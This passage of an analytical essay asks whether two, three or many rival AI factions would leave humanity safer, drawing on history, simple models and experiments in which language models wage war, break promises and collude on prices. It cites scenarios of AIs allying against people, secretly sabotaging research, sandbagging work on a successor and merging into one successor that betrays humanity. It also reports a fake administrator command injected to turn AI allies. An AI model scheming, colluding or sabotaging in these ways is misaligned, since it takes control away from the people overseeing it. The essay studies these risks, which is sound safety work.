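which is 19 per cent for two factions, 27 per cent for three and 65 per cent for ten.

Independence is doubtful for systems that companies train on similar data with similar methods. Whatever spoils the goals of one may spoil them all. Suppose that with probability c the factions share the same fate, so that either all are aligned or none is, and that otherwise their chances are independent. The probability of at least one aligned faction becomes

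0.1c + (1 − c)(1 − 0.9ⁿ).

| Factions | At least one aligned, c = 0 | At least one aligned, c = 0.5 | At least one aligned, c = 1 | More than half aligned, c = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 14.5% | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 19% | 10% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 38% | 10% | 0.01% |

If shared training means that either every faction would ally with humanity or none would, adding more factions does not raise humanity's chance of finding an ally. Even a partial correlation removes much of the benefit of having more factions, so two offer only a slightly better chance than one.

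The last column shows that if people need aligned AIs to hold most of the power, several independent factions are far worse than one. When the factions are equally powerful, the expected share of power held by aligned AIs is 10 per cent, however many factions there are. Moving from one AI to ten replaces a small chance that an aligned AI holds all the power with a good chance that humanity has an ally holding about a tenth of it. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein write that humanity may survive if a "critical mass" of the AIs is aligned. In a very large population of AIs, survival would be likely if that critical mass were below a tenth and unlikely if it were above.

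They also accept that a long war among the AIs could make several more dangerous than one. If a single aligned faction could always protect people except in a ruinous war, ten independent factions would be safer than one unless the chance of such a war exceeded 85 per cent. For two factions the limit is 47 per cent, or 31 per cent if c is 0.5. These limits are generous, because a faction with half or a tenth of the power may well fail to protect anyone even in peacetime.

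If no faction serves humanity, every figure for aligned factions in the table is zero. People would then have to make themselves useful to AIs that did not care about them.

### Humans as coalition partners

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that small states often gain influence by joining coalitions, and suggest that people could do the same even if most of the AIs were misaligned. That would depend largely on whether a coalition needed people.

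If two AI factions hold 48 and 47 per cent of all resources, people hold the remaining 5, and a majority decides the contest, then human support determines which faction wins. With three factions at 33, 32 and 30 per cent, human support makes no difference, because any two factions have a majority by themselves and people plus one faction never do. With four factions at 25, 24, 23 and 23 per cent, human support matters again, because two factions can form a majority only with the human share.

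People therefore have the most influence when two factions or two blocs are closely matched. With two factions, this advantage ends when the gap between them exceeds the 5 points that people can supply. If the factions' strength grows quickly while the human share shrinks, people may be able to tip the balance for only a short time.

A decisive share is also worth stealing, since the faction with 48 per cent could reach a majority by seizing people's 5 per cent. Its rival would have to protect people, or seize or destroy their resources first. Corcyra was in this position in 433 BC because of its fleet. It gained Athens as a protector, but within a few years rival groups of its citizens were massacring each other, one supported by Athens and the other by Sparta.

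### Would rival AIs bargain past people?

In *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, Thane Ruthenis argues that people could not benefit from rivalries between AIs for long, even if the AIs hated each other more than they disliked people. Ruthenis compares humanity to a tribe visited by two hostile industrial nations. The tribe knows the land, and in return for protection it offers to guide one nation to local resources and lead the other into a trap.

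The tribe's offer is a good one, but the two nations talk to each other far more often than either talks to the tribe. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the nation that received the offer hints at it to gain an advantage in another negotiation. Its rival grows suspicious, which makes the trap less likely to work. The rival then makes a counter-offer that the tribe could not match even if it knew about it, and the two nations settle at the tribe's expense. They settle because they had more chances to adjust the bargain to suit themselves, not because they have become friends.

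Ruthenis expects the gap between AIs and people to be much wider. AIs might inspect each other's code to check whether a promise was sincere, and might even hand their resources to a jointly built successor. People who could not state their values in a form that others could verify could not join such an agreement. No AI would have much reason to help them, because each additional party would reduce the others' shares.

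Fast communication does not by itself create trust. European governments exchanged telegrams throughout July 1914 and still went to war. If rivals cannot reach a bargain because one of them will be stronger later, more messages will not remove that obstacle. But rivals need less trust to divide up a third party than to end their rivalry, since each can take its own piece and watch what the others take. Prussia, Austria and Russia deeply distrusted one another, yet they partitioned Poland together in 1772 and again in 1795.

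A commenter disputed the history, arguing that colonial nations mostly raced and fought each other and that native peoples took sides. Their choices mattered, the commenter said, because the Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot. Ruthenis asked how often colonised peoples ended up better off for playing both sides, and the commenter conceded that they generally did not.

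Rivalry among strong powers helped weaker peoples only while the strong were willing to fight each other over them. In the eighteenth century Britain and France fought repeatedly for North America, and the native nations between them could get gifts, weapons and trade from both. After France lost Canada, the British commander Jeffery Amherst cut back the gifts and the supply of gunpowder, and many of those nations went to war with Britain in 1763. Goettlich's evidence shows that the colonial powers in nineteenth-century Africa seldom gave weaker peoples a similar chance to benefit from their rivalry.

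Goettlich attributes the European powers' later cooperation less to easy communication than to a shared idea of civilisation, which AIs with conflicting goals might lack. Another reason for it could apply to AIs more directly. When war broke out in 1914, officials and settlers in British and German East Africa wanted to keep it out of the colonies, partly because a few Europeans ruled many Africans and both colonies had faced uprisings in 1905. AIs that feared a human revolt would have a similar reason to restrain their quarrels. People strong enough to be valuable allies might therefore also be threatening enough to unite the AIs against them.

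Another comment suggests preventing such bargains by running AIs as services that keep no memory between requests and cannot tell who is asking. This may be sensible while companies still control the systems, but it would no longer be an option once factions controlled their own computers.

The more hopeful reply is that partly aligned AIs, which each care somewhat about people, could form a bloc around that shared concern, whereas AIs with unrelated goals have nothing in common to unite around. The others might form a bloc in response, as the Axis powers did in the Second World War, but theirs would be an alliance of necessity and more likely to break up. This argument is reasonable if several factions have some concern for people, but it fails if none does. Such alliances would also divide the AIs into two hostile camps, with people as part of what they were fighting over.

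Being on the winning side does not fully protect a weaker party. Britain and France went to war in 1939 after promising to defend Poland, and Polish forces fought alongside the Allies until 1945. About a fifth of Poland's pre-war population died. At Yalta in February 1945, Britain and the United States agreed that the Soviet Union would keep most of eastern Poland, and they accepted a Polish government built around Stalin's supporters. The Polish government in exile was not represented at the conference.

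## Experiments with people and language models

Experiments can change the number of powers while holding everything else constant, which never happens in history, and language models have made such experiments easy to repeat. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had models play a simple game of attack and restraint with either two or three players. War broke out in 65 per cent of the two-player games and 81.3 per cent of the three-player games.

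### Two players and three

In each round of this game, all players choose simultaneously whether to attack or do nothing, and a single attack ends the game. The best outcome for a player is to attack while the others do nothing, followed by peace and then mutual attack. The worst is to do nothing while another player attacks. The players know this ranking but not the number of rounds, which was capped at ten. Chupilkin used four models: GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini from OpenAI, Sonnet from Anthropic and Gemini from Google. Each model played 20 games against copies of itself in each condition, for a total of 80 games per condition.

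A third player could lead to more wars by being another possible attacker, even if nobody becomes more aggressive. Its presence might also make every player more willing to attack. Both effects seem to have occurred. In the two-player games, 79 of the 160 players (49 per cent) attacked, compared with 149 of 240 (62 per cent) in the three-player games.

A rough calculation can separate the two effects. Let w be the share of a model's two-player games that ended in war. If the players decide independently, each holds back with probability √(1 − w). Three players who are no readier to attack than two would then go to war with probability

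1 − (1 − w)^(3/2).

GPT-5 Mini, for example, went to war in 75 per cent of its two-player games. If the players decided independently, each held back about half the time, and three such players would all hold back in one game in eight. War would then break out in about 88 per cent of three-player games. The assumption of independence implies about 78 attacks in the two-player games, close to the 79 that occurred.

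| Model | War, two players | War expected from adding a player alone | War, three players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini | 90% | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 88% | 95% |
| Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| All four | 65% | 71% | 81% |

By this estimate, about 6 of the 16 percentage points come from having one more possible attacker and about 10 from greater readiness to attack. Most of those 10 points come from Sonnet, which had no wars in its 20 two-player games and six in its 20 three-player games. GPT-5 and Gemini already went to war so often that their war rates could not rise much, but their behaviour may still have changed. Even if all three players attacked in each of Sonnet's six wars, the attack rate among the other three models must have risen from 66 per cent to at least 73 per cent.

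Readiness is greater because a player benefits from restraint only if every other player also shows it, and each additional rival makes that less likely, as in the scramble for a buffer state. In the explanations that the models wrote before choosing, arguments for precaution or striking first rose from 28 to 34 per cent of the total when a third player joined, and arguments for testing cooperation fell from 51 to 41 per cent. Chupilkin acknowledges that such explanations are weak evidence of what caused a choice, but here they agree with the behaviour.

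The rules of the game favour this result. Because one attack ends the game for everyone, an attacker doesn't choose a target or have to face a third player who stayed out of the fight. The risk of facing such a player was Copeland's main reason for thinking several powers safer than two. Players also can't form alliances, help a victim or leave the fighting to others. The experiment therefore includes the main reason more rivals might be dangerous but leaves out most of the reasons they might be safer. It also stops at three players, so we can't tell from it whether a fourth or fifth would increase the danger further.

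The ranking of outcomes also matters. Being attacked while holding back is worse than a general war, so a player who expects an attack should always attack too. If rivals could each retaliate after being hit, the two outcomes might be almost equally bad, and they would have much less reason to rush to attack.

### Talking, and knowing when the game will end

Chupilkin also let the players send public messages, but only in games with two players. With messages, the share of games with a war fell from 65 to 42.5 per cent. The effect differed widely between models. The share fell from 95 to 90 per cent for GPT-5, from 90 to 50 for Gemini, and from 75 to 30 for GPT-5 Mini, while Sonnet never went to war with or without messages. Some players used the messages to propose rules. One GPT-5 player suggested that anyone who wanted to end the peace should announce it a round in advance, so that neither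 side had to fear a surprise.

Players could read a message only in the round after it was sent, so nobody had read one in the first round, when 33 of the 34 wars began. Even so, first-round wars fell from 51 to 33 when players could send messages. Much of the benefit must therefore have come from the prospect of talking, or from having to write a message for the other side to read, and little of it from receiving reassuring messages.

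Talking also protected peaceful players less than the total number of attacks suggests. The total fell from 79 to 41, but most of the attacks that disappeared had been mutual. One player attacked another that was holding back in 25 of the games without messages and in 27 of the games with them.

This experiment doesn't show whether talking would help three players as much as two. If three players with a message channel attacked as readily as two did, the extra player alone would raise the war rate from 42.5 to about 51 per cent. The rate could be higher, since each player would have two pledges to doubt, or lower, if a promise made in front of two others is harder to break.

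A known end date did far more harm than a third player. When Chupilkin told two players that there would be exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in war, 60 of them in the first round. In the last round a player has no future cooperation to lose, so it should attack. If both players expect that, they have nothing to protect in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. This argument has been known to game theorists for decades and appeared in the output of several models. It suggests that a standoff would be in danger if both factions knew the date it would end, for instance because one of them was about to complete a successor that would settle the contest.

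### Promises among seven powers

The board game Diplomacy includes much of what Chupilkin's game leaves out. Seven powers compete for Europe in the years before the First World War. Each turn, the players negotiate in public or in private, then submit their orders simultaneously. An army can rarely dislodge another of equal strength without support from a second unit, so players need allies, but nothing forces allies to keep their promises. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) built software that lets ordinary language models play the full game, including the negotiations.

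Four models each played France in eight games as a test of how reliably they kept their promises. One language model picked out the promises in France's messages, and another judged whether France's next orders kept them. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises on average and Kimi-K2, the least reliable, 51 per cent. The rate of broken promises varied more with the kind of promise than with the model.

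| Promise | Share broken, most to least reliable model |
|---|---|
| Not to interfere | 10–30% |
| Not to attack | 19–49% |
| To attack a third power together | 60–78% |
| To support another power's units | 66–76% |

The models thus mostly kept promises to leave others alone and mostly broke promises to act with them, which would make coalitions weak. If each partner takes part in a joint attack 40 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two partners will both take part in 16 per cent of cases, and three in about 6 per cent. A power that threatened all the rest would have little to fear from such an alliance, which is Mearsheimer's complaint about balancing among several powers. Broken promises of joint action would do less harm to a partition like Poland's, which depends mainly on promises not to interfere.

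Some of the broken promises were probably mistakes, because the judge counted a failure to act as a breach and the game engine rejected between 6 and 14 per cent of the orders that models submitted. The models had particular trouble with support orders. The judging was also imperfect, since repeated judgements agreed 84 per cent of the time in a check on 50 messages. Better players might keep more of their promises to help, or they might break them more skilfully.

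Before issuing orders, each power also rated every other on a five-point scale from enemy to ally. As a power gained territory, its relations with the others usually cooled, and except for Claude Opus 4, the growing power came to see the others as enemies. This matches balance-of-power theory, at least for attitudes. OpenAI's o3 grew large while staying on good terms with its neighbours. Those good relations may have held it back, because its lead over Kimi-K2 was larger when nobody could negotiate. Duffy and colleagues suggest that a power on friendly terms with its neighbours is reluctant to take their land.

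A coalition could also break up for reasons unrelated to strength. In another test, Mistral Small ran six powers that all started out hostile to Turkey, and Turkey had one round of negotiation to change that. Appeals to reason, fairness and empathy mostly failed. Lies improved relations in 11 per cent of attempts. A fake administrator's command inserted in a message worked in 31 per cent and produced by far the largest shifts in allegiance. Mistral Small is a small model and may be unusually easy to manipulate. But AI factions with this weakness would face a risk that states have never had to consider, which is that an enemy could take over an ally by sending it a message.

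The instructions affected the models' behaviour at least as much as the situation did. With the initial prompt, Mistral Small ordered its units to stay where they were 58.9 per cent of the time. Three successively more aggressive prompts cut this to 45.8, 40.8 and 24.1 per cent. The last prompt, which told the player that its units were "conquistadors, not castle guards", also raised the win rate of Devstral Small, another small model, from three games in ten to nine in ten. Standing still in Diplomacy is often poor play, so these figures do not measure how much the models favour war. They do show that a few lines of text can greatly change a model's behaviour while the number of powers stays at seven.

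### Balancing or leaving it to others

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested the preferences of seven language models directly, whereas results in the game Diplomacy also depend on skill. International relations experts wrote 400 short scenarios, 100 of them about alliances, and the models recommended what a state should do. Each alliance question offered a choice between balancing against a threatening power and one alternative, which was buck-passing, an attempt to dominate, or bandwagoning (joining the stronger side).

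Every model recommended balancing most often, but this is limited evidence that they preferred it, because balancing was one of the two answers to every question, while each alternative appeared in only some questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended buck-passing more often than the other models did, especially when advising China, Russia or Britain. Otherwise, the models differed little on alliances.

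If AI factions shared this preference, a leader would meet opposition more reliably than Mearsheimer expects. But the benchmark counts internal balancing (building up one's own strength) and external balancing (forming alliances) as the same answer, so it cannot show whether a model would join a coalition. The scenarios also did not vary the number of other states that might do the balancing instead. And a model that recommends balancing might not do it when it has to act. The models in Duffy's games promised help freely and then withheld it.

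### Nuclear crises between two powers

In Waltz's account, the typical danger of two-power systems is overreaction. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) provides a rough test of this, using simulated crises between two nuclear-armed states led by GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

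At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent reached threats of strategic nuclear attack. Full strategic war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were simulated accidents, in which the program replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more violent one without notifying the opponent. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one case and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other.

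Opponents backed down after only 25 per cent of nuclear moves, and after only 18 per cent of those that involved the use of weapons. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that conceded something, which ranged from a minor concession to surrender. The mildest action any model chose was to return to the starting line, which accounted for 6.9 per cent of choices.

If AI factions behaved like this, Waltz would be wrong to treat overreaction as the lesser evil. But several features of the simulation encouraged escalation. Every game had to have a winner, either by outright victory or by being ahead at the end, so a lasting standoff counted as a defeat for whichever side was behind and gave it a strong reason to gamble. The models also had nothing of their own to lose, and in some scenarios players were told that their opportunity might not come again.

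Deadlines had a strong effect here as well. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline, not counting one against itself, and won six of the eight with a deadline. Its median peak escalation per game rose from 175 (nuclear posturing) without a deadline to 900 (strategic threats) with one, on Payne's 1,000-point scale. All three strategic wars happened in games with deadlines. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could be partly responsible. Chupilkin's result makes the deadline itself a more plausible cause, because only the end date changed in that experiment.

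How the crises went also depended heavily on which models were playing. In a two-power scenario about an alliance under threat, Claude and Gemini reached strategic nuclear threats and finished within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same scenario for the full 40 turns without using a nuclear weapon, although one of them was slowly losing territory. In Chupilkin's two-player games, war rates ranged from 0 to 95 per cent depending on the model, a far larger difference than the one between two-player and three-player games.

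Language models seem less aggressive when they answer single questions than when they play whole games. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight newer models 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They varied the country being advised and the framing, and asked every version five times. On questions about how far to escalate, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 per cent for Baidu's ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 per cent of its answers, but it was also the model most likely to recommend no escalation.

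Part of the gap between 1.9 per cent of answers and 95 per cent of games exists because each game contains many choices, about 31 on average in Payne's simulation. If each choice had an independent 1.9 per cent chance of being a nuclear strike, 45 per cent of games would include at least one strike. The rest of the gap presumably comes from the crisis itself, in which each side responds to the other's moves and the losing side grows desperate. A standoff between AI factions would involve a very long series of choices, so even a small chance of a violent choice each time would matter.

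In the later benchmark, all five answers to an identical escalation question agreed only 43 per cent of the time, which is a reason to distrust small samples. Payne's 21 games were spread over seven scenarios and six pairings, and Chupilkin's results for each model rest on 20 games per condition. Samples of this size leave differences of two or three games in doubt, but not large ones such as the difference between Sonnet and GPT-5.

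### Would two rivals combine against people more easily than five?

None of these experiments includes a weaker party that the players could exploit together, but price-fixing does. Sellers who all keep their prices high gain at the buyers' expense, though each could gain more for a while by undercutting the others. The buyers' position is something like that of people among AI factions, and economists have studied for decades how the number of sellers affects buyers.

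In a standard textbook model, n sellers of identical goods share a monopoly profit of 1 in every period. A seller that undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once, after which the others cut their prices and nobody earns anything. Let d be the value of a unit of profit next period compared with one today. Keeping to the high price is worth (1/n)/(1 − d) and undercutting is worth 1, so the sellers can sustain the high price only if

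d ≥ 1 − 1/n.

To sustain collusion, two sellers each need to value the next period at least half as much as the present one. Five sellers each need to value it at least four fifths as much, because each has a smaller share of the market to lose and more to gain by undercutting the others.

Human subjects behave broadly as this predicts. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004) had people act as firms in markets of two to five firms. Pairs sometimes colluded, but groups of four or five did not. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) cites their study as confirming that collusion gets harder with more firms.

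Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers in the same way using language models in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*. Copies of a DeepSeek model, instructed to care about long-run profit, set prices for up to 1,000 rounds with no way to communicate. Each market size had ten runs.

| Sellers | Value of d needed in the textbook model | Prices above the competitive level | Average rounds until prices settled |
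|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 22% | 195 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 36% | 208 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 11% | 542 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 3% | Never settled |

Groups of five sellers were much worse at colluding than groups of two, but collusion did not decline steadily as the number of sellers rose. Groups of three kept prices higher than groups of two and took hardly any longer to do so. If these results carried over to AI factions, the important change would be from three factions to four.

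The five sellers failed to collude even though their instructions set d at 0.95, well above the 0.80 that the textbook model requires, so impatience does not explain the failure. Their written reasoning was full of worry about being undercut, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that uncertainty about what the others would do stopped them. This is less reassuring for people than a problem with incentives would be, because better communication, or just better judgement of one's rivals, might remove the uncertainty.

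Differences between sellers often lowered prices more than adding another seller did. Two similar sellers kept prices 22 per cent above the competitive level. That fell to 10 per cent when one seller cared only about immediate profit, and to 7 per cent when one could not see the other's past prices. A language model paired with an older kind of algorithm, which learns by trial and error, never reached a stable high price. A larger and a smaller version of the same model still raised prices by 21 per cent, although they took more than twice as long to do so. Prices were much higher with the newer GPT-5 Mini, at 57 per cent above the competitive level for two similar sellers, 36 per cent when one cared only about immediate profit and 42 per cent when one had less information.

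Some models also collude very well in markets with four sellers. Lee ran such markets for 200 rounds, using cheap models from four companies. All-Claude markets captured 79 per cent of the additional profit that a monopoly would bring, all-Gemini markets 72 per cent, and all-DeepSeek markets 24 per cent. All-GPT markets captured none, because their prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers away, which hurt the sellers without helping the buyers.

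Lee's sellers offered slightly different products, so a seller that cut its price did not win every customer. This helps to explain how four sellers could keep prices above the competitive level. If undercutting led permanently to competitive prices, Lee's figures imply that d would have to be at least about 0.56 for four sellers to sustain high prices, compared with 0.39 for two. The number of rivals still matters, but less than in the textbook model, where the cheapest seller wins every customer. For AI factions, the corresponding question is how much one could seize by breaking a bargain before the others responded.

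Mixing models did not reliably reduce collusion in Lee's markets. Markets that paired two different models colluded about as much on average as those with identical models, and only markets with one seller of each model colluded significantly less. Two GPT sellers out of four were enough to keep any market from settling. A group thus seems to be only as stable as its least stable members, and a larger group is more likely to include unstable ones.

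The leaders of these arrangements profited least from them. Gemini opened with the highest prices and kept them high, but in mixed markets it earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less. Similarly, if factions were exploiting people together, the one that held back most to keep the bargain might fall behind the others. It would then have a reason to abandon the bargain, especially if the gains made its rivals stronger.

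Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied two sellers of identical goods, where the cheaper one takes every sale. Language models that set a new price each round, with the full record of both sellers' prices, kept prices high. Models that saw only a summary of results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds drifted toward competitive prices when they faced copies of themselves. Both cases had two sellers, so results from experiments with language models may depend on details unrelated to the number of rivals.

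On balance, the pricing studies suggest that two or three factions could combine against people more easily than five could, but the comparison is loose. Members of a cartel must resist undercutting one another in every round, because the buyers come back each time with more money. Factions that wanted human land or data centres could divide them up once, as Poland's neighbours did, and the condition on d would hardly apply. The sellers in these experiments also could not talk to one another, while AI factions almost certainly could. Both differences would make it easier for a larger group to combine than the pricing results suggest.

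Undercutting a rival resembles attacking it, so the same results bear on how long a standoff lasts. Two sellers who keep prices high are at peace with each other, but buyers pay more. When five sellers fail to agree, they compete on price, which benefits buyers and harms only the sellers. AI factions that failed to agree might compete for human help, which would benefit people in the same way, or they might fight, which would leave people worse off than if the factions had colluded.

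## What changes when the powers are AI systems

Arguments about states usually depend on four assumptions: everyone knows who the powers are, their strength changes slowly enough to follow, they cannot bind themselves to keep a promise, and a war weakens even the winner. Each assumption could fail for AI factions, with some failures favouring a bipolar balance and others a multipolar one.

### Which systems count as one faction

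In late 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have the strongest public AI models. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese and some months behind. But these companies are not AI factions, because people still own and control the computers, and each company runs several models for customers whose aims conflict. If AI systems gained resources of their own, the divisions between factions might not match those between companies.

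In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, the company OpenBrain builds increasingly capable models. One of them, Agent-4, runs as 300,000 copies that act as a collective. Individual copies do not resist being shut down, which is routine in research, but the collective tries to survive and gain influence. Agent-4 designs the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's interests, so the two form one faction. Agent-3, also built by OpenBrain, is outside that faction and finds evidence that Agent-4 is secretly sabotaging research.

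Theft can also split a family of models. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, the Chinese system Deep-1 starts as a stolen copy of OpenBrain's Agent-2. It later cooperates with Agent-4, but as a separate party with its own goals.

Even identical copies of an AI might not remain allies. A participant in the online discussion *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* (2023) doubted that even near-copies would find it easy to cooperate, and expected most AIs to end up working with the people who had created them or worked with them most closely. Further training could also give copies different loyalties. This could happen in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, where the United States lets other governments adapt its leading model to their own needs. *AI 2027 Response* raises the possibility that an AI would fear its own successor and deliberately do poor work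 on it, which would make Agent-4 a rival of Agent-5.

Similar training could instead reduce the number of factions, if models from different companies turned out to have much the same goals and little to fight about. A standoff might therefore contain more or fewer factions than its members believe. How dangerous that mistake is depends on how many factions there were to begin with.

| Equal factions | Largest share if one splits in half | Largest share if two join |
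|---|---|---|
| Two | 50% | 100% |
| Three | 33% | 67% |
| Five | 20% | 40% |

If one of two factions splits, the other has half of all strength and faces two weaker opponents that may not help each other. With five factions, neither a split nor a merger gives any faction a majority. Uncertainty about the number of factions is therefore a reason to prefer several rivals to two. It also weakens the argument that two powers can easily watch each other, which holds only if each knows it has just one opponent.

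Governments may do as much as the AIs to determine how many factions there are. In the later scenario, three American AI companies are within about a month of each other's progress in early 2027. By November, a corporate merger and a presidential order have given one company most of their computing power. A world that seemed likely to have several factions could therefore end up with two, for reasons unrelated to the balance of power among the AIs.

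### Growth that rivals cannot see

In 1914 Germany's generals knew that Russia's army programme would finish in 1917. AI factions would find it harder to judge a rival's strength, which would depend on computing power and algorithms. They could observe only the computing power with much confidence, because large data centres are hard to hide but a better training method may exist only as a few files. In the later scenario, American intelligence notices that China's leading model has improved enormously in less than two months, but does not realise that a stolen copy of Agent-4 is the reason.

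Even evaluators with access to AI models have misjudged how fast the models improve. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete reliably, based on how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. Three months later it cut the estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

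The faster AI capabilities grow, the more dangerous it is for a faction to be a given number of months behind. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that open models trailed the best closed ones by about four months on narrow cybersecurity tasks and about seven months in simulated network attacks. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months in 2025, so followers have been catching up. But if the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every 8 months, a follower seven months behind can handle tasks 55 per cent as long as the leader's, and if it doubles every 4.7 months, only 36 per cent as long. A faction that knew exactly how many months behind it was could therefore still badly underestimate its weakness if it misjudged the rate of growth.

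In Powell's model, sudden shifts in power can cause preventive war. When growth is hidden, a faction may also attack because of a shift it only suspects. This danger increases with the number of rivals. If each rival has an independent 10 per cent chance of secretly overtaking a faction in a given year, the chance that at least one has done so is 10 per cent with one rival and 34 per cent with four.

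Beren Millidge argues in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (January 2026) that when there are several AI factions, a breakthrough by one need not let it dominate the rest. Millidge doubts that a self-improving AI would pull away from close competitors, because progress has so far required rapidly growing inputs, which suggests diminishing returns, and because chips and power stations take months or years to build. The leader would also have to use its intelligence to gain control before the others caught up. Millidge considers a cyberattack the fastest way to do this, and thinks that winning elections or buying up the market would probably take too long.

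A small lead might still compound until it became overwhelming, as often happens in strategy games such as Civilization, where more land brings more science and more soldiers. Millidge notes that large AIs might keep growing for longer than large empires did, because they would have less trouble coordinating their parts. But human players of these games recognise the danger and combine against the leader, who can beat any one of them but not all of them together.

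The more rivals a faction has, the more time they have to combine against it if it starts growing faster than they do. Suppose equally strong factions double their strength every 8 months, until one secretly starts doubling every 4.7 months. It immediately becomes stronger than a single rival, but it needs about 11 months to match two rivals combined and about 23 months to match four. In this respect, several factions are clearly safer than two, provided that the others notice in time and help one another. It is doubtful that current models would help one another, since those that played Diplomacy broke most of their promises to act together.

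In Millidge's experience, shifting coalitions in these games usually settle into two blocs, and very rarely three. The two blocs are almost equally strong and fight for the rest of the game. In Wayman's terms, such a system has several powers but two clusters, as Europe did in 1914. People might then be able to tip the balance between the blocs, but they would live among rivals constantly at war.

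Games are better evidence about whom players will join than about whether they will fight, because a player loses nothing real in a war. Millidge acknowledges that coalitions form more readily in games than they did in history, since players can communicate instantly and mostly care about winning. AI factions could probably communicate instantly too, but whether they would mostly care about winning depends on their goals. A faction that wanted resources for their own sake might settle for a share, and Millidge suggests that AIs could escape a stalemate by dividing the universe according to their strength on Earth.

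Space could also give a faction a reason to break the stalemate. Millidge expects defence to have the advantage over interstellar distances, so a faction that has settled a distant region could keep it almost indefinitely. Rivals would have to stop it before its probes were established, which gives them a motive for preventive attack. This would be harder for the strongest of five factions than for the stronger of two, because it would have to block launches by four rivals with a common reason to resist.

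### Binding promises and merger

Many of the dangers in the earlier models come from promises that nobody can enforce. AI systems may have a way around this problem that states lack.

Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compares two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what the other side conceals. Companies that merge avoid some of these costs, but then have to keep a larger organisation working toward its owners' goals. Two AIs could avoid both problems by building a third AI and giving it everything they have. The new AI would maximise a weighted average of its builders' utility functions, which are numerical scores of how much each builder values each outcome:

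U = wU₁ + (1 − w)U₂.

The builders could negotiate the weight w, which would presumably reflect their relative strength. They would have to inspect the new AI only once, while building it, which Dai thinks is much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running. Dai concludes that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into one.

The race ending of *AI 2027* contains a merger of this kind. In 2028 Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart have somewhat different goals, but they agree to support each other against people. Each convinces its country's military that the other country is building terrible weapons, and so gains a larger role in the armed forces. In 2029 the two AIs propose a peace treaty under which a successor they design together, Consensus-1, will replace them both. Governments expect Consensus-1 to serve both countries, but it inherits the goals of the two AIs and has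 no rival. People enjoy peace, new medicines and generous incomes while Consensus-1 consolidates its power and prepares to betray them.

The standoff in this story lasts a year or two and ends without a battle, but people lose the protection that rivalry might have given them. If factions can merge easily, a peaceful end to a standoff could be worse for humans than a limited war that leaves several factions in place.

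Merging may be difficult, though. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well?* began with the objection that AIs may not have explicit utility functions to combine, and compared AIs reading each other's code to people trying to cooperate by looking at each other's brain scans. Dai replied that AIs might acquire clearer goals as they improved themselves, and that even without clearer goals they could negotiate over the design of a joint successor. They would still need to understand the successor they were building, and in the later scenario the AIs have doubts about their own version of Consensus-1.

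Some goals are also hard to combine. Dai (2008), in *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers*, imagines one AI that wants at least 60 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants at least 60 per cent turned into staples. Neither values anything less. Suppose their successor would have a 90 per cent chance of succeeding with paperclips and an 80 per cent chance with staples. If it maximised its average result, it would always choose paperclips, so the staple AI would refuse to merge. Both might accept a successor that tossed a coin to decide which goal to pursue. But the toss would lower its expected chance of success from 90 to 85 per cent, so the two would have to build a successor that is irrational under standard decision theory.

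Different beliefs can prevent a merger too. In Dai's other example, two AIs are each 90 per cent sure of the combination to a safe, but they have different combinations in mind. An AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45 per cent chance and decide that neither was worth trying. Each AI therefore expects to do better alone. Two factions both confident of winning a war could refuse to merge for a similar reason.

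The delay between agreement and enforcement is another obstacle. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control*, it takes most of a year to make enough chips that can run only Consensus-1. Until then, the parties shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. They hope to keep undeclared computing power below 5 per cent of the original total. But 5 per cent would be half as much as everything still running openly, and a cheat could use it for training. A faction strong enough to profit from cheating during this period would have the same incentive to break its promise as a rising state.

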